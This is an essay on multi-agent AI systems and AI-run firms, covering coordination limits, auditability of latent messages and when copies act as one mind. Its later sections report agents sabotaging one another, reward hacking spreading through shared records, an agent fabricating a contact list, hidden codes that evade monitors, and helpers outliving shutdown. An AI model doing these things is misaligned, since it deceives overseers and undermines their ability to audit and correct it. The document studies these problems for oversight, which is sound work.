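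Their figure for withheld information is probably too low for a company whose workers specialize. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in these systems shared a coordinator and a workspace, so they had little to withhold. When agents have private information and work for different people, new kinds of failure appear. For example, an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs.

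**Information never sent.** A wider channel could fix this if it automatically sent each agent's whole context to the others. Four agents would then each have all the evidence, like the single agent that was nearly always right. The contexts could be sent as text or as internal states, as long as the combined material fit into one context. If the agents still had to choose what to send, they could still leave out evidence the others needed. Anthropic's early research agents had the opposite problem and distracted one another with too many updates.

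**Information sent and ignored.** *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which one agent had the right view but dropped it after the others criticized it. In another team, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence. More bandwidth would not help the first team, because the right view had already reached everyone. It might help a later agent in the second team check the evidence, but only if the agent looked.

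Discussion can make a good team worse even if it is more likely to correct a wrong agent than to mislead a right one. Let a be the probability that a round of discussion corrects an agent that is wrong, and b the probability that it misleads one that is right. In a simple model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, accuracy falls whenever it starts above

a / (a + b).

Suppose that in one round of discussion, 30% of the agents who are wrong switch to the right answer and 10% of those who are right switch to a wrong one. Discussion then lowers accuracy if more than 75% of the agents were right at the start. If 80% were right, 78% will be right after the round, because far more agents started with a right answer than a wrong one. This may be one reason why teams help less as single agents improve.

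Making agents more willing to believe one another is not enough to solve the problem, because they also have to recognize which messages to trust. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. A faster channel would also deliver false messages faster.

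**Conflicting actions.** Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. In the largest teams, agents using the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 completed most of its changes while working on shared files.

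Copies of an agent can interfere with one another because they make similar choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. A communication channel can prevent such accidents if the agents use it before they act. When agents that shared a computing queue had no other way to coordinate, they sent 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117. Even a very narrow channel would have let them agree to take turns.

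Communication is less useful to agents when their instructions conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model it tested began to sabotage the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the two older models ended by force or not at all. In many of the truces, the copies worked out that their instructions conflicted and asked a person to step in. Communicating helped them identify the conflict, but they could not learn from one another which language the company wanted.

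**Some work has to be done in sequence.** If each step depends on the result of the one before, extra agents have to wait. When a quarter of a job has to be done in order, a team can finish the job at most four times as fast as one agent, even if the rest takes no time. A wider channel would reduce the overhead of each handover, which might have reduced the losses in the Minecraft tasks, but dependent steps would still have to happen one after another.

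Even when agents can divide the work, growing a team past a certain size can increase the number of tokens each agent uses. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams that developed applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents.

### A central AI that reads everything

Patel's mega-Sundar would avoid some of these failures by learning from everything its copies have seen. If 200,000 AI workers replaced Google's employees and each produced a million tokens a day, including notes, code, messages and test results, mega-Sundar would have 200 billion tokens to read every day.

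The budget of $100 billion a year that Patel suggests in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay would pay for reading everything once a day. If reading costs $5 per million tokens, each daily reading costs $1 million, or $365 million a year, which is less than half a percent of the budget. The budget would cover a daily reading at any price up to about $1,370 per million tokens.

The executive's context is a much tighter limit. With the 200,000-token context that Anthropic's research agents had in 2025, the executive could read one token per worker per day. With 10 million tokens, it could read 50 per worker, which is a sentence or two. Holding all of the workers' tokens from one day would require a KV cache of nearly 30 million gigabytes, assuming the same cache size per token as Qwen3-8B, and the model would normally have to consult the whole cache for every token it wrote.

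Copies of the executive would therefore have to read the material in parts and report upwards. They might reduce each worker's day to 10,000 tokens, and combine up to 100 such reports at a time into another of the same length:

| Level | Copies | What each copy reads | Total length of their reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | One worker's day (1 million tokens) | 2 billion tokens |
| 2 | 2,000 | 100 reports | 20 million tokens |
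| 3 | 20 | 100 reports | 200,000 tokens |
| 4 | 1 | 20 reports | – |

The three upper levels add only about 1% to the reading, but they add delay even if sending is instant, because each level has to wait for the one below. If every copy could combine only two reports at a time, Radner's formula for the fastest arrangement would give 19 steps. Reading 100 at a time reduces this to four levels. If each level takes ten minutes, the executive is up to date 40 minutes after the end of the day, much sooner than the head of any human company.

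The AI executive would still receive only 200,000 tokens, a millionth of what the workers produced and an average of one token from each worker's day. At about three quarters of a word per token, a person could read that much in ten and a half hours, though the AI would read it far faster. It would again be getting "filtered reports", written by copies that had to guess what it would need.

Unlike a human chief executive, an AI chief executive could afford to go back to the original transcripts. Searching all 200,000 to answer one question would cost another $1 million, and the budget would cover about 270 such questions a day. A question about 1,000 workers would cost $5,000. This could be a great advantage over a human firm, but the executive would have to know what to ask.

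A firm of AI workers would have the most trouble with facts that matter only in combination. Among 200,000 workers there are about 20 billion pairs. If a copy had to read both workers' 10,000-token reports to check whether their plans conflict, checking every pair would take 400 trillion tokens and cost $2 billion a day, more than seven times the budget. The firm would have to guess which pairs to check, much as human firms do when they put closely related jobs in one department.

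Checking facts in pairs can also miss a problem entirely. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example with three independent facts, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, where the answer depends on whether their sum is odd. Knowing any two of the facts doesn't help predict the answer, which can only be determined from all three. If a payment service failed only when an odd number of three settings were switched on, three readers who each saw one setting would have good reason to leave it out of the summary.

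### How large an AI-run firm would grow

If AI makes it cheaper to coordinate work inside a firm, firms may become larger. Patel takes this argument from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. A company that hired its staff and rented its offices every morning would spend much of its time finding people and agreeing on terms. Employing people permanently avoids this, but then somebody has to coordinate them. A firm should therefore take on another activity if coordinating it internally costs less than buying it from outside.

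A payment company might need a fraud check that costs $100, whoever does it. Finding, negotiating with and checking a supplier adds $20, while managing the work internally adds $30, so the company buys the check. If AI reduces the internal management cost to $5, the company should do the work itself. Patel expects this shift to in-house work to be widespread, because an AI worker can communicate more efficiently with an exact copy of itself than with anyone else.

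But AI could also make markets cheaper to use. If AI agents could find and check a supplier for $2, the payment company would keep buying its fraud checks. In Anthropic's Project Deal, copies of one model made 186 deals for different owners, which suggests that AI agents can already handle simple bargaining. Under Coase's argument, firms should grow only if their internal costs fall by more than the cost of dealing with outsiders does.

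There is some reason to expect AI-run firms to grow larger, since workers in one firm can exchange complete transcripts, whereas a supplier would usually keep its transcripts secret. But Kim and colleagues' teams needed more turns as they grew, and conflicting instructions caused trouble even among copies of the same model. An AI-run firm might therefore expand first into activities it can keep fairly separate, such as serving more customers or opening more branches, because activities that all depend on one another would be harder to add.

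Firms might also grow for reasons that have little to do with communication. In *Looking back from 2041*, a scenario not intended as a prediction, the largest companies have the most data about what management methods work, so they are best placed to start new automated firms. Regulators eventually break up many of the resulting giants, which reduces efficiency less than it did when people ran companies.

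### Why internal planning needs an outside test

A firm could coordinate its workers perfectly and still make something nobody wants. Patel takes this point from an essay by Gwern Branwen, who argues that any system of internal planning needs an outside measure of success. For firms, that measure is profit and loss. Similarly, a machine learning model is trained to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the right ones. Planning within a firm can be faster and more efficient than market competition, but it may drift away from what customers want unless a slower, less biased measure corrects it.

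An AI-run firm might need this correction more than a human-run firm. Suppose its customer service agents, their reviewers and the executive are all copies of one model, and the model wrongly believes that customers prefer long explanations. The agents write long replies, the reviewers rate them highly, and the executive sees excellent ratings. Better communication would spread the mistake more consistently, and the firm would discover it when customers left.

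Simulations do not remove the need for this test. Patel imagines the central executive simulating three years of competition before it buys a company, but the simulation would rely on the same model's beliefs about customers and rivals. He also suggests letting departments try different approaches and giving more money and computing power to those that perform well. This would let the firm run the outside test internally, provided that the departments sell to real customers and the executive does not simply grade them.

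Profit is also a slow and crude signal. A firm whose workers make millions of decisions in a quarter gets one profit figure for all of them and can learn very little from it about any particular decision. Separate accounts for each product or branch would give the firm more to learn from. But customers may still take months to react, so AI workers that plan faster would make more decisions before the results of earlier ones are known.

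Coase's and Branwen's arguments support different conclusions about how large a firm should grow. As a firm takes over its suppliers, it loses the outside prices that showed whether its own departments were doing well. If it also takes over its competitors, dissatisfied customers have nowhere else to go, and it can remain profitable while serving them badly. As internal coordination becomes cheaper, a firm may be more tempted to grow past the point where the market can correct it.

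Copying could make market selection more powerful. Competition removes bad human firms but cannot multiply the good ones, whereas owners could copy a successful AI-run firm, change something in each copy and keep the versions that earn the most. This works only if the copies really differ. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's rewards. Nearly identical firms could likewise all make the same bad investment at once, leaving no rival with a better idea to copy.

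Evans and colleagues propose building some of the disagreement into AI institutions. They compare these institutions to a courtroom, where the judge, lawyers and jury have separate roles no matter who fills them, and argue that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. An AI-run firm could follow this advice by having another developer's model audit its accounts and test its products. That model might catch the false belief about long explanations before customers left, but it could also share the belief, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

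## Whether people can follow and correct what AI workers share

An outside auditor, whether a person or another developer's model, needs a record to examine, and slow written communication produces one as a by-product. The engineer's one-page report leaves out most of a month's work, but the chief executive can file it, an auditor can compare it with the test results, and a court can order the company to produce it years later. When two copies of a model exchange internal states instead, they save time partly by not writing such a report.

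### What a written record is good for

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that companies log each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results so that investigators can reconstruct how a failure happened. A log can have gaps, since each entry captures only part of what happened (*Auditable Agents*, 2026). It can also be complete but so long that nobody finds the decisive step. Better records and search tools help with both problems, but they help less when the harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable, because no single step was decisive.

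A record is weaker evidence if the worker under investigation wrote it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers how a company could show that its agents had permission for everything they sent. An agent's own log is not enough, because the agent may have left something out. A mail gateway's log is better evidence if every email has to pass through the gateway and a different team runs it.

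People also have to read the records. If 200,000 AI workers produced 200 billion tokens a day, about 1.3 million people would have to read eight hours a day to keep up. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers with too many requests start approving them by reflex. They suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Written reasoning can also mislead, because it does not always match the computation behind a model's answer. Reid and colleagues still consider it one of the best available tools for spotting misbehaviour.

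An internal state is much harder to use as evidence. The company could save the KV cache and list the documents the sender had read. But for 30,000 tokens, the saved file would contain about 2.2 billion numbers, and a person would have to find the sender's conclusions somewhere among them.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) treats text as a point where people can inspect a system, and proposes tracking how much step-by-step computation the system can do between such points. A model that writes out its reasoning reaches such a point with every token. In the LatentMAS chain, three agents may each take 40 to 80 steps before the fourth writes the first text, so the chain can run for up to 240 steps without producing anything people can read.

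### Whether a narrower channel is easier to read

Richard Ngo suggests in *AGIs as collectives* that limiting bandwidth could help with safety. The modules inside a single AI may develop specialized ways of signalling to one another, but the members of a collective need a standard language, which people might be able to follow. AI workers could still send one another data at any speed, so Ngo proposes that slowing this exchange might make a collective easier to interpret.

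Donald Hobson replied that a limit could make AIs' messages easier or harder to follow. If the AIs have one really important bit to exchange and gigabytes of slightly useful data, a one-bit limit lets an observer see which bit matters. But AIs under a tight limit would also compress their messages, and a perfectly compressed message looks like noise to anyone who cannot decompress it, because good compression removes the regular patterns that codebreakers search for.

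English is so regular that an average character carries only about 1 bit. The same regularity lets a reader spot a misprint or guess a missing word. Suppose the payment company's agents removed this regularity by numbering 256 common faults and sending each number as eight bits. An auditor would need the list to read a message such as 10110010, and without it could not even tell whether a digit was wrong, since every combination stands for some fault.

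A company that wants readable messages therefore has to control the code agents use as well as the rate at which they communicate. Reid and colleagues suggest paraphrasing each message before delivery, which can disrupt many hidden codes but not all. They also advise against training agents on the monitors' scores, because agents might learn to evade the monitors. They think agents could coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people cannot read, so requiring plain language may reduce efficiency.

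### Messages that are partly text

Liu prefers text when people need to review the messages. For work that needs both strict audits and a lot of detail, Liu suggests sending a short readable statement along with an internal state.

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyLaT*, trained small models to communicate in this way. Each message starts with six lists of numbers that stand in for the agent's reasoning, followed by a short text with its answer. Three agents discussed each question over two rounds. For comparison, the researchers trained one version that used only text and another that used only internal states until the final round. Five of the eight question sets were ones the agents had practised on:

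| Messages | Accuracy, practised sets | Accuracy, new sets | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 69.1% | 40.6% | 505 | 5.5 |
| Mixed | 69.5% | 38.3% | 72 | 1.5 |
| Internal states only | 66.9% | 38.3% | 57 | 0.7 |

Over all eight sets, the mixed version scored 57.8%, compared with 58.4% for text and 56.2% for internal states. It used a seventh as many tokens as text, and all of its loss in accuracy came from the new sets. The models had only 1 to 3 billion weights, so the loss could be different for the much larger models that a company would use.

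An observer of the mixed team can read what each agent decided but not why. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden part remains opaque. When people dispute a decision, an auditor often needs the reasons more than anything else.

Mixed messages may be more valuable when agents know different things. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026), several specialists each received part of the evidence and sent a coordinator a short statement along with their full KV caches. The coordinator answered 22 of 65 problems exactly right, compared with 15 when the specialists sent only text, although with so few problems chance could explain some of the difference. The caches did carry evidence, since 10 of 21 correct answers became wrong when the researchers removed a specialist whose evidence was essential.

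However, the coordinator relies on the hidden part, which can be false even when the statement beside it looks fine. A reviewer who reads only the statements will not notice the error.

### Checking a hidden message

Some checks establish where a message came from. Brito and Baquero attached a digital signature to each cache. Their software accepted all 774 unaltered messages and rejected all 295 altered after sending. Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put a watermark in the numbers themselves and report no misses or false alarms in 1,500 handoffs. A signature on the engineer's report would prove who wrote it, but not that the repair works. Liu makes the same point about internal states, which can carry harmful content even when the sender is genuine.

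Checking the content is harder. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, trained a small model to read facts from a cache and compare them with the sender's public statement. In artificial tests, the model flagged 93.1% of false messages, which contradicted the cache on one fact, while a check of the text alone caught none of them. The model also flagged about 5% of honest messages.

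Even this detector would be hard to use if false messages were rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are false. The detector would catch about 93 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so more than 98% of its alarms would be false. With a stricter setting, it would catch 84 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Wang and colleagues also found that the detector was unreliable against a sender that tried to evade it.

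Unsafe behaviour can appear even when nobody intends it. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) used only harmless material to train the components that translate internal states between different models. A two-agent team's score for complying with harmful requests still rose from 4.4 to 31.1 out of 100. The agents had not changed, so a company that tested only the individual agents would have missed the problem. Retraining the connections alone can repair much of this kind of damage.

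### How a bad habit spreads

Bad habits can also spread through messages that anyone can read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and predictions of each fixed in advance. The agents were given programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions told them not to write code just to pass the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

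When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could look at the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether it had been accepted. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy a cheat because the word "accepted" may act as permission and because the code gives them a method that works. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the code.

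An honest agent's warning to the team about the faulty test worked much better if it came before the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. When the warning came before, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when it came after. An audit that reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but was only 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings.

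These figures may not apply to every company. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming problems, and most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The agents' weights stayed the same, so the habit spread through the shared record. Managers of people may have weeks to notice a bad habit before most of the staff pick it up, but AI workers who read the same record can all pick it up within one round. A company should therefore check work thoroughly before marking it as accepted. Vaid recommends hidden tests, because the agents cannot write code to satisfy tests they cannot see.

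More bandwidth might make such habits harder to contain. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, even though the new record was empty. Among agents that had not seen a cheat, 32% cheated. When fresh agents took over with only written notes from agents that had seen a cheat, 39% cheated, so the notes seem to have left out most of the habit. A full transcript or KV cache would probably pass on more, though Vaid did not test this. Starting again from short notes may therefore be an easy way to break a habit.

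People can understand a mistake that AI workers share in plain text and still fail to correct it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Another agent created an empty file named after the list, and agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Reid and colleagues think that labelling each shared file with its author and the evidence behind it would have helped.

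### Owners who know less than their firm

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel expects the knowledge gap between the AI workers who run a firm and its shareholders to widen, because only the workers would learn more. Shareholders of a human firm can also learn about problems when departments contradict one another, former employees talk, or a worried accountant goes to a regulator. If AI copies share everything and agree with one another, shareholders might not learn about problems in these ways.

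A better-informed executive would not necessarily tell the shareholders more. If it had its own aims and shareholders could not check its claims, it could credibly give them only vague answers, like the biased regional manager.

But an AI-run firm could make checking much easier, because it can keep a transcript of everything its workers read and write. If a day's transcripts ran to 200 billion tokens, an outside auditor's model could read a random 1% of them for $10,000, at $5 per million tokens. The size of the gap would then depend heavily on whether shareholders had a right to the transcripts and whether the workers communicated in text. Reid and colleagues warn that companies whose systems nobody can interpret may be unable to meet basic compliance duties.

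Once people find a fault in the model, copying can make it easier to correct. A company that wants 1,000 employees to stop overstating how well their repairs work has to convince each of them, whereas it can retrain one AI model and give every copy the new weights. A bad correction would spread just as widely, so the company should test it on a few copies first.

Retraining the model does not change the notes and records that its copies use. A retrained worker that opened a record full of cheats that had been accepted might start cheating again, so the company would have to clean up the record too. Workers with their own fine-tuning might also need separate corrections.

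Ngo adds that a collective may be harder to retrain than a single AI, especially if it consists of copies of an agent that trained alone. When a team succeeds or fails, it can be difficult to tell which members were responsible. An agent that starts to learn a useful skill may disrupt the others at first, and because this lowers the team's score, the agent learns to stop.

A correction also has to reach every copy that is still running. Agents can start helpers, which may keep running after the company shuts down the agent that started them. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that a shutdown order pass automatically to an agent's helpers, and that every agent have a time limit in case the order does not arrive.

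## When many communicating copies count as one mind

If copies A and B of an AI worker exchange everything they learn about a payment fault, a company could describe them as one worker or two. Bostrom suggests that a collective might gradually become a unified intellect as its parts grow more integrated. "One mind" can mean three things. A system might act as one agent, with its parts doing what a single decision-maker would have them do. It might have one body of knowledge, so that every part can use whatever any part learns. Or it might have one consciousness. These meanings need to be considered separately, because two rival shops that work from the same manual share a body of knowledge without acting as one agent.

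### Acting as one agent

Researchers study the first question with a model called the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, several agents each receive their own incomplete observation of the world's state and choose an action. Their combined actions change the state and produce a single reward that they all share. A plan specifies each agent's action after every sequence of observations it might receive, and the best plan has the highest expected total reward. Since no agent has a private interest, any loss compared with a single agent comes from the agents' separation.

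*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) describes a standard example. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a treasure, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either. Each agent can open a door or listen, and an agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Neither agent knows what the other hears or does.

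In a simplified version, each agent listens once, then both act at the same time. Aras and Dutech (2014), in *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs*, give the reward as 20 if both open the treasure door and 9 if only one does. Suppose the team loses 100 if either agent opens the tiger's door and gets nothing if both doors stay shut. Both agents hear correctly 72.25% of the time, both mishear 2.25% of the time, and they disagree in the remaining 25.5%.

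If each agent trusts its own ears, the average reward is

0.7225 × 20 − 0.2775 × 100 = −13.3.

The best they can do without communicating is to leave both doors shut and get 0. If they can tell each other what they heard, they should open a door only when they agree, which gives

0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 100 = 12.2.

They then do exactly what a single agent with both pairs of ears would do, and each has to send only one bit.

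Planning becomes much harder when the agents act repeatedly. A single agent can condense everything it has heard into one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left, and base each choice on that. Two agents that cannot talk can't do this, because A's best action also depends on what B has heard and what B expects A to do. With two steps there are 729 possible joint plans, with three about 4.8 million, and with four about 206 trillion. Oliehoek and colleagues compared three ways of searching for the best four-step plan, and the fastest took 53 minutes while the slowest took five days.

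Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved how hard it can be to plan for agents over a limited number of steps. For a single agent that can see the state of the world, planning is P-complete, so a computer can do it in polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For a single agent with partial observations, planning is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. For two or more agents with partial observations, it is NEXP-complete. Even checking a proposed plan can then take exponential time, and finding one probably takes far longer in the worst case. P and NEXP are proven to differ, so no method can solve every two-agent problem in polynomial time.

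The proof uses a tile puzzle. Two agents each learn one position on a huge grid and must name a tile to put there. They are penalised if they name different tiles for the same position, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring positions. If they cannot talk, they can avoid every penalty only by agreeing beforehand on a valid pattern for the whole grid, which has about a trillion squares when each coordinate has 20 binary digits. If they could talk after learning their positions, they would only have to find two tiles that fit.

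*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that no procedure can always find the best plan if the number of steps is unlimited. But a single agent with partial observations already has this problem, so it does not result from having separate agents.

### When a team reduces to a single agent

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved that a team can avoid the extra difficulty if communication is free, instant and complete. With such communication, agents can never do worse by sharing every observation, because they could work out what messages they would have sent under any other way of communicating and behave identically. Sharing everything gives them all the same history, so one plan based on that history can direct them all. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single agent. If the combined observations always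 reveal the true state, it is P-complete.

Communication makes no difference if every agent already sees the whole state, or if no agent sees any of it. Much the same is true of copies that have all read the same material.

The agents may not have to pass on all their evidence. In a method by Asmar and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, each agent only proposes what the whole team should do. The others infer what it must have observed to make that proposal, much as a friend who suggests a restaurant implies that it is open and affordable. The table gives average rewards for two agents in three test problems. The tiger problem here is the full version, with repeated listening and other penalties, so its scores are not comparable with those above:

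| How the agents coordinate | Tiger | Meeting on a 27-square grid | Mars rovers, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share all observations | 59.5 | 2.2 | 23.9 |
| They share only proposals | 58.5 | 1.6 | 19.8 |
| One agent directs both, using only its own observations | 34.3 | 0.6 | 16.4 |
| Each follows its own plan and ignores messages | −68.1 | 0.6 | 15.3 |

In the tiger problem, the best published plan for agents that cannot communicate scores 13.5. Agents that ignore messages do much worse because each acts as if it controlled the other.

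Proposals worked almost as well as full sharing in the tiger problem but fell further short of it in the other two. In all three problems the evidence to be shared was tiny, often a bit or two per step, so the tests don't establish how well a proposal could replace sharing everything learned in a month of work. The method also requires each agent to know how the others make decisions, which might be easier for copies of one model than for people.

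### Delay, cost and different goals

Real AI workers do not meet Pynadath and Tambe's conditions. The agents in their model receive every message instantly and without error, remember everything, and absorb messages without effort. Pynadath and Tambe note that a fuller model could include the mental burden of processing messages.

Communication delay affects how closely a team resembles a single agent. Oliehoek and colleagues proved that a longer delay never increases the expected reward of a team's best plan. With no delay, the team is equivalent to a single agent, and if messages arrive only after the work is over, it does no better than a team that can't communicate. In the simplified tiger problem, communication is worth 12.2 points. If waiting for messages reduced the reward by 5 points, the agents should still wait, but if it reduced the reward by 15, they should leave the doors shut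 without waiting.

When sending a message carries a penalty, the agents also have to decide which messages are worth sending, and planning is NEXP-complete again. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of finding the best plan for any class of problem they studied. Messages can still improve the team's performance.

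In practice, teams can use simpler rules. Pynadath and Tambe examine a system called STEAM, in which an agent that sees the team reach its goal tells the others if

τ × M > C,

where τ is the probability that some of them have not noticed, M is the cost of their carrying on regardless, and C is the cost of the message. Suppose A repairs the payment service and there is a 30% chance that B will waste $1,000 of computing on the same fault. A should send the message if it costs less than $300. Pynadath and Tambe found that this rule still tends to produce more messages than necessary.

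Different goals undermine the argument for sharing everything. If B wanted to be the only one to open the treasure door, it could report the opposite of what it heard, so that A would usually see a disagreement and stay put. Knowing this, A would ignore B, and they would again be guessing separately. The copies that bargained over a folding bicycle in Anthropic's market had the same weights and a good channel, but they count as two agents here because each had reason to hide its owner's limit from the other.

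Perfect communication would let a large group act as one agent that doesn't have to guess what each member knows, but the group would still have to choose among everything its members could do together. If ten agents each have ten possible actions, the group has ten billion joint actions. Asmar and Kochenderfer note that planning for a team that shares everything becomes exponentially harder as agents join.

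### When one copy's knowledge is the whole system's

Logicians use the term "distributed knowledge" for everything that would follow if the members of a group pooled what they know. Any company has this, however badly its employees communicate. The four copies in Anthropic's hiring test had enough distributed knowledge to choose the right candidate, but most models still chose the wrong one. A system has one body of knowledge in a stronger sense if each part can use what the others have learned.

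How close a group of copies comes to this depends partly on how often they synchronize. Imagine 1,000 copies that run continuously, write 50 tokens a second each, and exchange everything at regular intervals. Halfway through an interval, each copy lacks what all the others have done since it began. Suppose too that when one copy learns a useful fact, another needs it after D days on average, and could need it at any moment. If the copies synchronize every T days, the probability that the other copy needs the fact before it arrives is

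1 − (D/T) × (1 − e^(−T/D)).

For D = 1 day, this gives:

| Time between exchanges | Others' work a copy lacks, on average | In tokens | Chance that a fact arrives too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 8 minutes | 25,000 | 0.0006% |
| One hour | 3 weeks | 90 million | 2% |
| One month | 41 years | 65 billion | 97% |

If the copies exchanged information every second, any of them would give nearly the same answer to a question. With hourly exchanges, this would still be true of most questions, but perhaps not during an outage, when one copy may need within minutes what another has just found. With monthly exchanges, the copies would be more like colleagues who trained together and meet at a conference. They could all explain the refund policy, but perhaps only one would know which log file became unreliable last week.

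The copies could not sustain the exchanges in the first row by sending text. Together they write 50,000 tokens every second, which would fill a 200,000-token context in four seconds. They would have to select what to send, so some of what each copy knows would stay private. They could instead average their weight changes after every training step, which keeps the weights identical. But each copy would still have its own context, including whatever a customer told it a moment ago. A group of copies can therefore share one long-term memory while each attends to something different.

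### Modules, members and cut cables

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo distinguishes a collective of AIs from a single AI made of many modules. Developers train the modules together on one objective, so each learns its part in a fixed arrangement. The members of a collective learn as individuals and cooperate because cooperation benefits them. Each member is generally intelligent, can take on different roles and may have large-scale goals of its own.

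Ngo expects the modules of a single mind to work together more efficiently than the members of a collective, and suggests that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. A collective is more flexible because it can reorganize, for example by changing how its members debate. Ngo thinks it would probably be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single AI, since its members may pursue different goals. But competition between them could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour.

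By this distinction, Patel's firm of copies is a collective, because the copies share their training but did not train together as parts of one mind. A company could make them more like one mind by training the whole team on its joint results. This would probably make them better at working together and worse at working alone.

Donald Hobson doubted, in a comment on Ngo's essay, that there is a natural line between one AI and several, and compared the question to deciding which icy lumps count as planets. Hobson listed nine degrees of relatedness between two AI systems, for agents that each combine a neural network with a separate memory. The examples from the payment company are additions:

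| Degree | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical in every bit | Two copies with the same weights and context |
| 2 | One is a later stage of the other | A on Monday and A on Friday |
| 3 | They share an earlier memory | Two copies started from A's context on Wednesday |
| 4 | Same network, no shared memory | A payments worker and a deliveries worker |
| 5 | One network comes from training the other | The original model and its version for fraud checks |
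| 6 | Both networks come from a common ancestor | The versions for fraud checks and for legal work |
| 7 | Same design and training, different random start | Two runs of one training recipe |
| 8 | Same design, different training | A similar model trained only on legal texts |
| 9 | Different design | An outside auditor's model |

These degrees describe how two systems are related by origin, and more closely related systems do not always act more like one agent. Two models at degree 9 that shared a goal and all their evidence would be closer to a single agent than the bargaining copies, which were at degree 4.

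Hobson also proposed two tests for whether the parts of a system are separate AIs. One is whether the parts treat each other as players in a game, for example by acting randomly so that the others cannot predict them. The other is to imagine cutting every cable between two halves of the system. If both halves would keep pursuing goals, they were already two AIs.

Half of a company's AI workers would carry on if they were disconnected from the other half, whereas half the layers of a neural network would produce nothing useful. But this test can also count parts as separate even though they act as one agent while connected. For example, copies that average their weight changes at every step all build the same model, yet each could keep learning alone if disconnected.

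### One model with many voices

Evans and colleagues also question the line between one mind and many, arguing that the debates reasoning models write out make a single model work like a society. Their evidence that the debates improve accuracy comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately encouraged and strengthened them. They take the result as a sign that good reasoning is a social process even within one mind.

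The result is better evidence that disagreement helps reasoning than that a model contains several minds. All the voices come from the same weights and appear in the same context. None has private evidence or waits for messages, so they always meet Pynadath and Tambe's conditions for reducing a team to a single agent. If somebody deleted one voice's lines, the same model could write them again. *Superintelligence 5* makes the related point that groups of people benefit from their variety of approaches, but one fast system could also try different approaches at different times.

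Evans and colleagues also describe agents that start new copies of themselves, give them parts of a task and then recombine the results. The number of agents can therefore change during a task. If agent A starts two copies, there are soon three contexts, each containing something the others lack. If both copies then report back and stop, only A's context remains, along with whatever the reports included.

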